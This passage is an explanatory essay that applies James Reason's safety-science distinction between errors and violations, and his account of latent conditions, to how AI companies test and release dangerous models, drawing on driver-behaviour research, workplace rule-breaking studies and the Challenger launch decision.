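# Errors and Violations: What Safety Science Says About Releasing Dangerous AI

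## Errors, violations and latent conditions, and how they bear on releasing AI

Safety science studies why accidents happen in hazardous work, such as flying aircraft, running reactors or treating patients, and how organizations can prevent them. Much of it concerns human failure. James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, developed an influential classification of these failures. He separated errors, where someone tries to do the right thing and fails, from violations, where someone knowingly breaks a rule. He also looked behind both for weaknesses that managers and designers had built into the organization much earlier, and came to call these latent conditions.

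The classification also applies to AI companies, some of which now have to decide whether to release systems that may be able to help a stranger break into a computer network or make a weapon. A company can release a dangerous system because nobody there saw the danger, or because people saw it and went ahead. Better tests help in the first case but do little in the second, where the company's reasons for going ahead have to change or someone has to be able to stop it.

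### Slips, lapses and mistakes

Reason (2008), in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, sorted errors by what the person intended. Involuntary movements are not errors. If a person's actions differed from the plan, the error is a slip (a wrong action) or a lapse (a forgotten one). If the actions went to plan but missed the goal because the plan was bad, the error is a mistake. A physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip. A nurse who delivers a dose late has had a lapse. A physician who adjusts a drug for a kidney patient with the wrong formula has made a mistake, and so has a junior doctor who does not know that kidney patients need an adjustment.

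Reason divides mistakes into rule-based and knowledge-based ones. The physician with the wrong formula made a rule-based mistake, which means using a bad rule or using a good rule where it does not apply, as when a family doctor in a flu epidemic takes a child's meningitis for flu. The junior doctor made a knowledge-based mistake, the kind people make when they have no ready rule and must work out an answer on the spot.

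Slips happen mostly to practised people in familiar surroundings, when their attention is elsewhere. In about 40 per cent of absent-minded slips, a habit replaces the intended action. In 1982 a bus driver in Wales drove a double-decker under a low railway bridge, on a route he normally drove in a single-decker, and six people died. Reason warns against judging the size of an error by the size of its consequences. The same lapse of attention can lead someone to switch on the kettle instead of the toaster, which is funny, or to work the wrong control in a nuclear plant, which may be a disaster.

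The UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work in Britain, uses nearly the same scheme in its guidance for managers, *Reducing error and influencing behaviour* (1999). It groups slips and lapses as "skill-based" errors, lists rule-based and knowledge-based mistakes alongside them, and treats violations as a separate category. Its definition of an error is narrower than Reason's because it covers only unintended actions that lead to an undesirable outcome. Reason also counts the ones that do no harm, which he calls "free lessons". His wider definition is more useful for a company that tests AI models. An engineer who tests a harmless model with the wrong settings has made the same slip as one who does so with a dangerous model, and the company can learn from the slip that did no harm.

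### Chernobyl and the separation of violations from errors

Reason (2008) recalled in *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour* that the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in April 1986 first interested him in violations. The operators were testing a safety device, a generator that would drive the emergency cooling pumps for the two or three minutes between a loss of outside power and the start of the standby diesels. Reason found that the people who planned the test made mistakes, and that an operator's slip let the reactor's power fall below the level the test required. Then, in the last half hour, the operators shut down one safety system after another. These were violations rather than slips or lapses, because the operators departed from the procedures on purpose to keep the test going, though they apparently did not understand what the reactor would do.

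A violation is a deliberate departure from a safety rule, usually by someone who does not intend harm. Errors and violations also tend to have different causes. Reason traces errors to incomplete thinking, through inattention, forgetting or missing knowledge. He often traces violations to rules that specify too much. After each accident someone adds a prohibition, so the list of permitted actions shrinks as an industry ages, while the job still requires as many actions as before. *Predicting Errors, Violations, and Safety Participation Behavior at Nuclear Power Plants* likewise ties violations more to attitudes and errors more to limits in processing information, a difference that studies of drivers and workers have tested.

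Chernobyl is a more complicated case than this account suggests. Soviet scientists told a meeting in Vienna in August 1986 that the accident came from an improbable series of rule violations by staff, and the advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found the explanation plausible. The group then had no evidence on whether the rules suited the reactor. In *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), it described features of the design as a primary influence on what happened. In the state the reactor had reached, more steam in the core strengthened the reaction. The emergency rods took 18 seconds to go in, and at first they could strengthen the reaction in the lower part of the core. Designers, operators and regulators had also communicated badly. The case supports Reason's distinction, because switching off a safety system on purpose differs from misjudging a power level. It gives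 much weaker support for blaming the disaster on the violations, which Reason does not do. He describes the operators as caught in a double bind, with a task beyond their competence and a test plan that itself called for disconnecting the emergency cooling.

### Four kinds of violation

Reason distinguishes violations by what prompts them. A routine violation is a shortcut that has become the normal way of working, like the track walkers wear across a park because the paved path is longer. Routine violations are common where managers rarely punish violations or reward compliance. An optimizing violation serves a personal aim unrelated to the task, such as excitement. Reason's example is a mariner who steers close to an approaching ship to show off his handling.

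A situational violation comes from the conditions of the work. British Rail forbade shunters, the workers who couple wagons together, to stand between wagons while an engine was pushing them. On some wagons the coupling was too short to reach unless the buffers were squeezed together, which happened only at the moment of contact. The only immediate way to couple these wagons was to stand between them, and a number of shunters died each year. An exceptional violation happens when something has already gone wrong and a person breaks a rule to deal with a new problem. HSE classes the Chernobyl operators' violations as exceptional. Its classification leaves out optimizing violations.

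*Understanding procedural violations using Safety-I and Safety-II*, a small study of community pharmacies, identified 31 violations by pharmacists and their staff and classed 14 as routine, eight as situational, five as exceptional and four as optimizing. These are too few, and depend too much on what people chose to disclose, to give rates for pharmacies, let alone for other settings. The examples are more informative than the counts. Staff dispensed from unsigned prescriptions issued by a local practice, for instance, or skipped steps in an accuracy check because the workload was high.

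None of this amounts to recklessness. *Managing human reliability*, guidance from Western Australia's Department of Mines and Petroleum, uses "reckless" for only one of its four types of violation, breaking a rule despite known dangers to oneself and others. A violation can even be the right thing to do. When the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea in 1988, the emergency procedure required workers to gather in the galley, which lay in the path of a later fireball. Most of those who obeyed died. Some divers ignored the instruction, climbed down to the bottom of the platform and reached a rescue boat. Whether it is safe to follow a rule depends on whether the rule is good, and this applies to rules about testing AI too.

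### Active failures, latent conditions and the Swiss cheese picture

Reason uses the term "active failures" for slips, lapses, mistakes and violations by people in direct contact with the hazard. These failures do their damage at once. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990), he argued that investigators stopped too soon when they found one. He thought they should also consider decisions by people far from the control room, such as designers, executives and regulators, because the bad effects of those decisions can lie dormant for years until a local event triggers them. He cited an industry analysis of 180 event reports from nuclear plants in 1983 and 1984, which listed 387 root causes. He reckoned that operators had initiated only about 8 per cent of them, and that most of the rest began in maintenance or in management decisions. The figures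 come from a single industry and from reports its own members filed, so the exact share matters less than the fact that it is small.

The capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* off Zeebrugge in 1987 shows the mechanism. The ship had left port with its bow doors open. Two officers had to supervise three operations in widely separated parts of the ship, and the captain assumed the doors were shut unless someone told him otherwise. Management had earlier turned down a request for warning lights on the bridge because of the cost. After the accident, it fitted them to other ferries for a few hundred pounds each.

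Reason argued in 1990 that sensible managers make such choices because money spent on production has a fairly certain return and produces quick, clear feedback. Money spent on safety buys an absence of events, and the feedback on it is intermittent, often misleading, and may become compelling only after an accident. When the two compete for the same budget, production tends to get the money, even though no one has decided that safety does not matter.

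Ten years later Reason (2000), in *Human error*, gave the idea its best-known picture. A hazardous system has many layers of defence, such as alarms, automatic shutdowns, trained people and procedures. Each layer is like a slice of Swiss cheese, with holes that open, close and move. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, because the next slice stops the hazard. An accident happens when the holes in many slices line up for a moment. Active failures make some of the holes, and latent conditions make others. Latent conditions such as understaffing, time pressure and poor equipment also help to produce active failures. By this time Reason had replaced the term "latent failures" with "latent conditions", and he noted that the decisions behind them need not have been mistaken. He also compared active failures to mosquitoes. People can swat them one at a time without ever running out of them,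 so it is better to strengthen the defences and drain the swamp of latent conditions where they breed.

*The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* points out that the model draws attention to randomness and away from deliberate action. This bias matters for decisions to release a product, because holes that line up by chance are a good image for a hospital ward on a bad night but not for a manager who removes a layer of defence. Reason also conceded in 1990 that his notion would fail if investigators could identify latent weaknesses only after an accident, since almost any past decision looks like a cause once something has gone wrong.

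### The two routes to a dangerous release

A safety framework is an AI developer's own published set of rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards they trigger. In a capability test, the developer gives a model tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, and scores the results. The developer is trying to find the best the model can do, so the score depends partly on the tools and the number of attempts that the testers allow. A release decision is a decision to make a model available to the public or to the developer's own staff and systems. In Reason's picture, the capability test is one slice, the review of its results is another, and the safeguards and the monitoring of users after release are two more.

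Unlike a reactor's slices, these are often the responsibility of a single company, and the same launch date affects them all. A tight schedule can make the holes line up by shortening the test, hurrying the review and leaving the safeguards unfinished.

The two routes to a dangerous release also match errors and violations only roughly. A tester may skip a required test while sure that the model is harmless, and so break a rule without seeing any danger. An executive may see the danger clearly and still violate nothing, if the company's framework does not forbid the release. Because AI developers largely write their own frameworks, this mismatch is greater for them than for a railway or a power station, and critics can cite it as one of several ways the categories fit AI badly.

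### One release, five ways

Suppose a company's framework requires testing models on forty practice computer networks. If a model breaks into ten or more, the company may release it only with filters that block requests for help with hacking. The new model can break into twenty-four. The company releases it without the filters, and criminals use it. From outside, the event looks the same under any of the following explanations.

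Suppose first that an engineer loaded the wrong test settings. She meant to use the current file, which allows the model 200 steps on each network, but picked last year's, which allows 20, from a list of similar names. The model broke into three networks. This is a slip, and HSE's guidance describes a similar one. A chemist at a works that made two chemicals with similar names transposed figures in a calculation. One reaction then ran with 70 per cent of the base it needed, and the explosion destroyed the plant. Nobody had set up a check on the calculations. HSE says training cannot eliminate slips and lapses, but better design can make them rarer and less harmful. Here, better design would mean test software that stops when the settings differ from the approved ones. The company could also run an older model with a known score alongside the new one, since a sharp drop in the older model's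 score would reveal the mistake.

Alternatively, the company forgot the test. The framework requires a repeat after the last round of training, and the engineer was about to start it when a server failed. She spent the afternoon on the server, then moved on to the next item on her list. HSE describes a tanker driver who had nearly finished filling his vehicle with flammable liquid when he closed the valves to answer a telephone, then drove off with the hose still attached. The standard remedies for such lapses are fewer interruptions and a visible reminder, such as a half-completed checklist. A physical block is stronger, but the tanker installation had no device to stop a driver from pulling away while connected. The equivalent at an AI company is release software that will not publish a model without a fresh test result.

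An analyst can also draw the wrong conclusion from a correct result. The test correctly reported twenty-four, but the analyst had once seen a high score from a model that had been trained on the answers, and he concluded that the same thing had happened again. This is a rule-based mistake, because he misapplied a rule that had worked before. In HSE's example, an operator ignored the high-level alarms on a tank because he thought it could not have filled so quickly. He did not know that someone had fitted a wider pipe. The usual remedy is training based on good procedures, along with better communication about what has changed. It would also help to have a second analyst interpret the result without hearing the first one's explanation. If the analyst had read "24" as "4", the error would have been a slip, and a clearer display would help more than training.

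Suppose the test takes three weeks and the launch is one week away. The head of testing skips the test and writes on the form that the previous model's results still apply. This is a violation, and the remedy depends on which kind. If the schedule made compliance impossible, the violation was situational. HSE's advice is to plan better, which here could mean starting the test earlier, shortening it or moving the launch, and to make it easy for staff to report such pressure. If the company has launched its last four models this way, the violation has become routine. Managers need to monitor compliance, explain what the test is for and drop any rules that serve no purpose, so that people take the remaining ones seriously. If the test was on schedule until equipment failed the night before launch, the violation was exceptional, and HSE recommends practice in handling abnormal situations and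 less pressure to act fast in them. If the head of testing skipped the test because he found it tedious, the violation was optimizing, and the remedy might be supervision or a change of job.

Reason argues that the benefits of a violation are usually immediate and its drawbacks remote. He would rather increase the benefits of compliance, through rules that are quick and workable, than increase the penalties. That advice suits a worker who saves ten minutes by skipping a step, but it may not be enough for a company that stands to gain a great deal by launching before a competitor, because no redesign of a safety test will make compliance as rewarding. In that case, there is a stronger argument for enforcement by someone who does not share in the gain.

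In the last version, the company had cut its testing team a year earlier, during a quiet spell between launches, and nobody who remained knew how to get a model to perform its best on hacking tasks. The two testers followed the written procedure and correctly reported that the model broke into six networks. They made no slip and broke no rule on the day of the release. The missing expertise is a latent condition, and whoever created it may have had good reasons and may since have left. The people who set budgets can address this by asking, before a cut, which tests the company will no longer be able to do well, and by tracking the testers' numbers, skills and workload as they would track a broken alarm. Reason observed in 1990 that organizations rarely have channels for this kind of information, and that most learn about safety from accident reports, which come too late.

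Actual releases are likely to combine these cases. The cut in staff could be why the test takes three weeks, and so why the head of testing skipped it. His decision can also be both a violation and a mistake, because he knowingly broke the rule and may have wrongly believed that the previous model's results carried over. Reason calls this combination a "misvention", from mistaken circumvention, and applies the term to the Chernobyl operators. The violation calls for a schedule with room for the test, and the mistake calls for an explanation of why one model's results are weak evidence about the next. HSE warns against forcing a failure into one category, and observes that people often take mistakes caused by poor training for violations. If the company only dismissed the head of testing for breaking the rule, his successor would face the same schedule and quite possibly hold the same belief.

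## What studies of drivers and workers show about errors and violations

Reason traced errors to limits of attention and knowledge, and violations to motives and working conditions. If he is right, people who make many errors will not always commit many violations, and a measure that reduces one may do little to reduce the other. Psychologists have tested this most thoroughly on drivers, because there are millions of them, they often break rules, and their crashes can be counted.

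### The Driver Behaviour Questionnaire

In the late 1980s Reason and his colleagues at Manchester wrote the Driver Behaviour Questionnaire (DBQ), a list of 50 things that drivers do wrong. In a study published in 1990, they asked 520 drivers how often they did each one. The list included violations, such as speeding, errors, such as misjudging the speed of an oncoming car, and lapses, such as trying to pull away from a traffic light in third gear. A version in *Dimensions of aberrant driving behaviors and their association with road traffic injuries* has 21 slips, nine lapses, 17 deliberate violations and three "unintentional violations". Drivers rate how often they do each one from 0 (never) to 5 (always). By Reason's definition, the unintentional violations are errors.

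The Manchester team analysed the answers with factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together across respondents. Researchers treat each group as a sign of one underlying tendency, or factor, and can score each respondent on it.

Three factors emerged: violations, dangerous errors and relatively harmless lapses. Violations declined with age, but errors did not. Men of all ages reported more violations than women, while women reported more of the harmless lapses. The team concluded that errors and violations have different psychological origins.

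Other researchers have found the same broad division, though the details vary. *Aberrant driving behaviour* (1995) found three factors in the questionnaire answers of 135 drivers in Western Australia: general errors, dangerous errors and dangerous violations. Young drivers made more of the dangerous errors. The number of factors is partly the analyst's choice. In *A quarter of a century of the DBQ* (2015), De Winter, Dodou and Stanton applied a standard statistical test to one large dataset and got either three factors or between eight and eleven, depending on how they ran it. They kept two, errors and violations, because these appear in almost every version of the questionnaire and are the easiest to interpret.

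Evidence from outside the questionnaire supports the age and sex differences. In police records, speeding falls steadily with age. In an analysis of crashes published in 1977, 25 per cent of the men at fault had been driving too fast for the conditions, against 12 per cent of the women. Offences at signs and traffic lights, however, stay roughly constant after the age of 30. De Winter and colleagues think that older drivers commit many of these by accident, because they see less well and are less able to divide their attention. A police officer would record both a young man's deliberate speeding and an older man's failure to notice a stop sign as offences, so an outside record of a broken rule does not show whether anyone meant to break it.

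De Winter and colleagues also collected evidence that error and violation scores are related to different traits. In one study of 101 people, violations correlated with thrill-seeking (0.29, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship) and errors did not (−0.07). In another, errors correlated at about 0.35 with scores on tests of noticing hazards, and violations at only about 0.10. Both studies fit Reason's view that errors depend on what a driver can do and violations on what he is willing to do.

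### Which kind predicts crashes

Parker, Reason and colleagues (1995), in *Driving errors, driving violations and accident involvement*, surveyed more than 1,600 drivers and compared their answers with the crashes they reported. Hudson, Verschuur and colleagues (2016), in *Bending The Rules*, summarise the result: drivers who reported more violations had more crashes, even after the researchers allowed for age, sex and how much each person drove. Reported errors and lapses did not predict crashes. For some years afterwards, researchers believed that only violations predicted crashes.

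Later, larger samples weakened that conclusion. De Winter and Dodou (2010), in *The Driver Behaviour Questionnaire as a predictor of accidents*, identified 174 studies that had used the questionnaire. Overall, self-reported accidents had a correlation of 0.13 with violations, across 42 samples, and 0.10 with errors, across 32. The correlations were 0.07 and 0.06 among results that came from more complex analyses or from papers that reported only significant findings. In 2015, de Winter and colleagues found almost the same figures in 67 samples for violations and 56 for errors.

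| Compared with | Violations | Errors | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes that drivers reported, 2010 | 0.13 | 0.10 | de Winter and Dodou |
| Crashes that drivers reported, 2015 | 0.13 | 0.09 | de Winter and colleagues |
| Crashes in official or company records | 0.04 | −0.03 | de Winter and colleagues |
| Measured driving speed | 0.24 | −0.08 | de Winter and colleagues |

A correlation of 0.13 is small. Squaring it shows that differences in reported violations can account for less than 2 per cent of the differences in reported crashes. Researchers still cite the 2010 result as proof that the questionnaire has "good predictive validity", as in *The self-reported driving and pedestrian behaviour of adults with developmental coordination disorder*.

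De Winter and colleagues reply that no questionnaire could do much better, because crashes are rare and depend heavily on luck. They simulated five million drivers with different underlying risks and correlated each driver's risk with their number of crashes. The highest possible correlation was √(m / (m + 1)), where m is the average number of crashes per driver. Drivers typically report about 0.5 crashes each over three years, which gives a maximum of 0.58. Official records contain only about 0.16 per driver, which lowers the maximum to 0.37.

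By the same reasoning, correlations should rise when researchers follow people for longer. They did among 975 new drivers whom British researchers surveyed four times in their first three years. Within single surveys, the average correlation with crashes was 0.14 for violations and 0.11 for errors. Combining all four surveys raised these to 0.24 and 0.19. De Winter and colleagues then put both scores into one model, along with age, sex and mileage. Violations remained a clear predictor of crashes, while errors had only a small weight, which disappeared when the researchers ranked the data to limit the influence of extreme answers.

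### The same people reported both

Anders af Wåhlberg, a Swedish traffic researcher, thinks even these small correlations come largely from having the same person answer the questions about driving and the questions about crashes. Drivers who like to present themselves as careful may underreport both violations and crashes, and drivers who recently crashed may remember more of their bad driving. Either tendency would produce a correlation even if violations had no effect on crashes.

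*The Manchester Driver Behaviour Questionnaire as predictor of road traffic accidents* (2011), by af Wåhlberg and two colleagues, compared the questionnaire with both reported and recorded crashes in four groups of private and professional drivers. The questionnaire predicted the crashes that drivers reported but not those in the records. Af Wåhlberg and de Winter then debated the questionnaire in *Commentaries and Responses to "The Driver Behaviour Questionnaire"* (2012). In *The Driver Behaviour Questionnaire as accident predictor* (2015), af Wåhlberg, Barraclough and Freeman repeated an earlier meta-analysis with many unpublished results added. They concluded that the true correlation between violations and crashes is probably very close to zero, and below 0.07. They also suspected that published results were inflated, although the difference between published and unpublished results was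 not statistically significant.

Violations correlate less with recorded crashes than with reported ones partly because recorded crashes are rarer. If violations correlate at 0.13 with reported crashes, and the highest possible correlation falls from 0.58 to 0.37, the correlation with recorded crashes should be about 0.08. De Winter and colleagues found an average of 0.04, but their seven samples included fewer than 1,800 drivers and riders in total, too few to reliably distinguish 0.04 from 0.08. In one of these samples, only 24 of 651 motorcyclists had a crash on police record. Official records also miss many crashes. So af Wåhlberg is right that nobody has shown that the questionnaire predicts recorded crashes to a useful degree, but the data do not show that violations are harmless.

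Measured speed is better evidence because it doesn't depend on what drivers report. In 20 samples with 6,353 people, those who reported more violations drove faster, in both real cars and simulators, but those who reported more errors did not. This supports the distinction between errors and violations and shows that people's reports of their own violations contain some truth, though the link between violations and crashes remains uncertain.

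Reports of errors are probably less accurate than reports of violations, because people remember deliberate acts better than mistakes they never noticed. New drivers crash much less often after their first few years, as their skill improves, yet their self-reported error scores stay about the same. Investigators find that unintended error contributes to about half of road accidents. The weak link between reported errors and crashes may therefore reflect people's limited knowledge of their own errors more than how dangerous errors are. When an organization asks its staff about failures, they can tell it which rules they bend, if they trust it enough, but not which mistakes they have failed to notice.

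The questionnaire also makes errors and violations look more closely related than they are. Among the 975 new drivers, the two scores correlated at 0.52, so people who admitted to one tended to admit to the other. In driving simulators, where researchers could watch people drive, the two were slightly negatively correlated, and people who broke the rules may have been more skilful drivers.

### Rule-breaking at work

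British Rail commissioned research on its shunters after investigators implicated violations in railway accidents. Free (1994) carried out that research in *The Role of Procedural Violations in Railway Accidents*. In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, Reason drew a general lesson from the shunters' deaths. Standing between two moving wagons does not by itself kill anyone, but it leaves no room for a stumble or misjudgement that would be harmless elsewhere. Hudson and colleagues describe the same mechanism offshore. Someone who skips isolating the electricity before a repair usually comes to no harm, unless a colleague turns on equipment by mistake. They add that people who break a rule nearly always assume that everyone else is following the rules.

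Violations might also predict accidents better than errors do because they reduce the margin for error. Everyone makes errors, and most do no harm, so the difference between people is how much margin they leave. An AI company that skips a test before release also reduces its margin. The release does no harm if the model is harmless or the filters work, but the people who skipped the test may be relying on the filters, while the people who built the filters rely on the test.

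Hudson and colleagues also asked whether offshore workers who had not broken rules were likely to do so later. They called people who dislike breaking rules "sheep" and people who do not mind breaking them "wolves".

| | Had not recently broken rules | Had recently broken rules |
|---|---|---|
| Dislikes breaking rules ("sheep") | 22.5% | 14.1% |
| Does not mind ("wolves") | 33.8% | 29.6% |

The largest group was wolves who had not yet broken a rule, so a manager who counted only past violations would have missed them. The shares could come from a sample as small as 71 people, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The paper does not conclude that companies should hire only sheep. It argues that a firm of sheep may go bankrupt, while a firm of wolves will probably blow something up.

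In another study, researchers surveyed 182 operators and supervisors on North Sea installations. Four things predicted who would break rules: expecting to have to bend them to get the work done, confidence in one's own skill, seeing opportunities for shortcuts, and poor planning of the work. Together they explained 64 per cent of the variation in rule-breaking. A rival model, in which people comply only if supervisors catch and punish them, explained 20 per cent on its own. Adding it to the four factors raised the total only to 67 per cent. Reason concluded that concentrating on supervision and punishment would bring only marginal improvements.

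That conclusion goes further than the data allow. Reason himself remarks that most predictions of behaviour reach only 20 to 30 per cent. One likely reason for the much higher figure here is that he defines "expectation" as a person's own estimate of how likely they are to break a rule, so using it to predict rule-breaking is close to predicting rule-breaking from itself. De Winter and colleagues found a similar fault in the DBQ, in which one item, hitting something while reversing, is itself an accident. The comparison with punishment has another weakness, because all 182 people worked in one heavily regulated industry, probably under fairly similar supervision. If everyone faces much the same chance of punishment, that chance cannot explain why some people break more rules than others, even if they would all break more without it.

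The finding about planning and expectations is more convincing, because other evidence points the same way. In a survey of 4,000 people at a large petrochemical plant in north-west England, 80 per cent used the written procedures for jobs critical to safety or quality, 30 per cent for solving problems and 10 per cent for maintenance. About half of both operators and managers relied on "black books", private notes on how to do the job. Safety researchers call the way people actually work *work-as-done*, and the way the written procedure describes it *work-as-imagined*. Workers explained that the job would not get done if they followed the procedure to the letter, that they did not know a procedure existed, or that they trusted their own experience more. Departing from a procedure without knowing it exists is an error rather than a violation, although an auditor who compared the work with the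 manual would see no difference.

Hospital studies also show how much rule-breaking depends on the task. In a survey described in *Defining the methodological challenges and opportunities for an effective science*, nurses at two well-regarded children's hospitals reported how often they departed from the rules for giving medicines. They did so more in emergencies than in routine work, more in some units than in others, and more when checking a patient's identity than when documenting the dose. The reported rates did not differ between the two hospitals. In *Identifying violation-provoking conditions in a healthcare setting*, researchers observed and interviewed 23 consultant anaesthetists and found that violations depended on the nature of the rule, the individual, the profession, and the situation. Neither study could establish how many patients the violations harmed, but they suggest that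 an organization should ask which rules its staff break, and under what conditions, before it asks who breaks them.

### Do errors and violations need different remedies?

Reason and his colleagues argued in 1990 that errors and violations have different causes and so need different remedies. The usual advice is to use training, reminders and better design for errors, and to change attitudes, incentives or enforcement for violations. A questionnaire cannot confirm this advice, because factor analysis shows which answers go together but not what would change the behaviour. A proper test would apply both sorts of remedy to similar groups of people and count errors and violations separately. Most workplace safety studies count accidents or injuries, which can come from either.

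*Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 100 such studies, covering 120 measures to prevent accidents. About a third of the studies were of high quality and a quarter were of moderate quality. There was strong evidence that measures aimed at groups or whole organizations worked better than those aimed at individuals. Engineering controls, such as removing a hazard or replacing a dangerous material, worked better than other approaches, and worked best when they did not depend on workers deciding to use them. Safety regulation and enforcement also helped, but less.

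These results only partly fit the classification. A control that works whatever the worker decides protects careless people and deliberate rule-breakers alike, so the person who installs it does not need to know which of them caused the last accident. Software that blocks the release of untested models would stop both an engineer who forgot the test and a manager who chose to skip it, though not an executive with the authority to change the software. The distinction matters more for weaker measures, because training does little for someone who knows the rule and ignores it, and a fine does little for someone who never saw the warning light.

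Incentives should affect violations more than errors, because nobody chooses to make an error. The ILO Encyclopaedia, a reference work of the International Labour Organization, describes two American mines that rewarded workers for safety over 11 and 12 years. Days lost to accidents fell to about 11 per cent of their earlier level in one mine and about 2 per cent in the other. The savings were between 13 and 28 times the cost of the programmes, depending on the mine and the year, and the effect did not fade. But the figures compare each mine with its own past, so other changes over the decade may have contributed. A bonus for few accidents also gives workers a reason not to report them, although days lost are harder to hide than minor cuts. The mines also counted accidents rather than violations, so miners may have broken fewer rules, or they may have paid more attention and made fewer errors.

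The evidence therefore supports part of the advice. It favours changing the work over correcting the worker, for both errors and violations, and it shows a smaller effect from enforcement. It does not show that training fails to reduce violations or that incentives fail to reduce errors. Enforcement can still be a good choice despite its smaller average effect, because a regulator can apply a rule to every firm in an industry, including firms that would never redesign their work voluntarily.

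### From individuals to companies

Drivers and offshore workers are individuals, while the decision to release an AI model usually involves several people who answer to a company. Some of the findings should still carry over, because people make the company's decisions. Managers at the petrochemical plant, for example, used private notes almost as often as operators did. The four factors from the North Sea also describe a hurried launch quite well. People expect to have to bend the rules to meet the date, feel sure that they understand the model, see a shortcut and have not planned enough time for the test. A company can look for these conditions before anyone breaks a rule. The findings on age and sex carry over much less well, since knowing that young men speed does not help predict which firm will skip a safety test.

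Drivers and workers also differ from AI executives in who bears the risk. A driver who speeds may die in the crash, and a shunter who stands between wagons may be crushed. Even so, Reason found that habitual violators overestimate their control and underestimate their chances of harm. An executive who releases a dangerous model may have the same illusions, but most of the harm would fall on other people, while the company keeps the revenue. Studies of workers who endanger themselves cannot show how much that difference matters. Similarly, the weak effect of punishment on offshore workers is poor evidence about whether fines or legal liability would change a company's decisions. Those remedies target firms rather than employees, so judging them requires evidence from firms.

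Such evidence will be hard to collect. The simulation by de Winter and colleagues shows why, if its formula also holds for companies. Among firms averaging one serious accident per hundred firms, even a perfect measure of recklessness would correlate with accidents at only about 0.10. Researchers can detect a correlation that small among thousands of drivers, but only a few companies develop the most capable AI models. A long run without an accident is weak evidence that a company is careful, and a single accident is weak evidence that it is worse than its competitors.

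Af Wåhlberg's criticism applies more strongly to companies than to drivers. AI developers largely test their own models, judge whether they followed their own frameworks and decide which incidents to disclose. A company that wants to look careful can understate both its rule-breaking and its accidents, which would hide any connection between them. In the driving research, measuring speed helped because it did not depend on the driver's account. The nearest equivalents for an AI company would be dated test logs, the number of days between a finished model and its release, and incident reports from customers or outside investigators. An outsider could use these to check whether a required test took place and how long it lasted, but not why someone cut it short. To learn why, an investigator has to read what people wrote and said at the time, as others have done for a few well-documented disasters.

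## The Challenger launch and two accounts of how organizations accept danger

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked through a seal in one of its booster rockets. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had recommended against launching in the cold, but NASA went ahead.

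At first most people concluded that NASA's managers had known the danger and launched anyway to keep to the schedule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan read the files of the presidential commission that investigated the accident, which held more than 200,000 documents from NASA and its contractors. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, she concluded instead that managers and engineers had together come to accept damaged seals as normal over several years. She calls this the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually accept a warning sign or a lowered standard because nothing has yet gone wrong.

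### Five years of damaged seals

Each booster consisted of segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints between them. Every joint had a primary ring and a secondary one as a backup. NASA classed the seals as "Criticality 1", which meant that a failure would probably destroy the shuttle or kill the crew.

Engineers had not predicted any damage to the seals in flight. But *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) reports that hot gas had eroded primary rings on 14 of the 24 missions before *Challenger*'s final launch, including nine of the last ten. On most of those nine flights, gas had also leaked past the primary ring. Engineers found erosion on secondary rings too.

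In Vaughan's account, everyone expected the shuttle to come back with some damage because it was a new design and NASA meant to reuse it. When engineers found an eroded ring, they first treated it as a heightened risk. They looked for the cause, usually found something peculiar to that flight, and fixed it. Then they used tests and calculations to work out how much erosion a seal could stand. If the damage was within that limit, they declared the seals an "Acceptable Risk" and recommended the next launch. When worse damage appeared on a later flight, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted. The limit rose in small steps, each supported by an engineering analysis.

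This pattern fits the early flights better than the later ones. Vaughan writes that most launches had no booster anomalies and that the damage seemed random. Sedlar and colleagues report erosion on only five of the first 14 flights, so an engineer could reasonably have seen each case as a local fault. That explanation was much weaker after nine cases in ten flights, but by then the group no longer thought erosion needed explaining. A manager responsible for the boosters later said that, because NASA had accepted and expected erosion, "it was no longer considered an anomaly to be resolved before the next flight". The Criticality 1 rating was supposed to hold up launches, but NASA repeatedly waived it, citing the earlier successes. Thiokol suggested that NASA treat the O-ring problem as closed, though nobody had solved it.

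### The night before the launch

On 27 January, the forecast for the next morning was about −1 °C. Thiokol's engineers had too few tests to know whether the seals would work below 12 °C. Thirty-four people in Utah, Alabama and Florida joined an emergency telephone conference, where the engineers recommended against launching, which they had never done before.

The engineers had set themselves a deadline so that NASA could decide before midnight, when expensive launch preparations would begin. To meet it, they divided up the work and faxed their charts without checking them together. NASA's managers found errors that contradicted the engineers' argument, and challenged the engineers more harshly than usual. Thiokol's staff then left the call to confer, and its managers overruled the engineers. When they returned, they recommended launching. NASA's staff did not know that the engineers still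 objected, and the engineers did not know that people at the other two sites had expected the launch to be cancelled.

After the accident, two investigators who were not engineers plotted the temperature at every launch against the damage to the boosters and found a clear link between cold and damage. Thiokol's engineers had the data that night, but nobody had drawn the chart. Vaughan also found that all but one of the engineers expected further damage rather than a catastrophe. The one who feared a catastrophe kept quiet because of NASA's conventions about who could speak.

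Better detection would therefore have helped, and it needed only an ordinary analysis that would have taken a day or two. A schedule with room for delay would have provided the time. It is less clear whether enforcement could have helped, because that depends on whether anyone broke a rule.

### The amoral calculator and two other kinds of firm

Robert Kagan and John Scholz, who studied how governments regulate business, described three images of the firm in a 1984 essay, *The Criminology of the Corporation and Regulatory Enforcement Strategies*. Each explains rule-breaking differently and calls for a different kind of regulator.

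| Image of the firm | Why it breaks rules | What the regulator should do |
|---|---|---|
| Amoral calculator | Breaking the rule pays | Act like a police officer: inspect often and punish heavily |
| Political citizen | It thinks the rule is unreasonable | Act like a politician: persuade, and change the rule if the firm has a point |
| Organizationally incompetent | Its managers misunderstand the rule or fail to control their staff | Act like a consultant: explain and advise |

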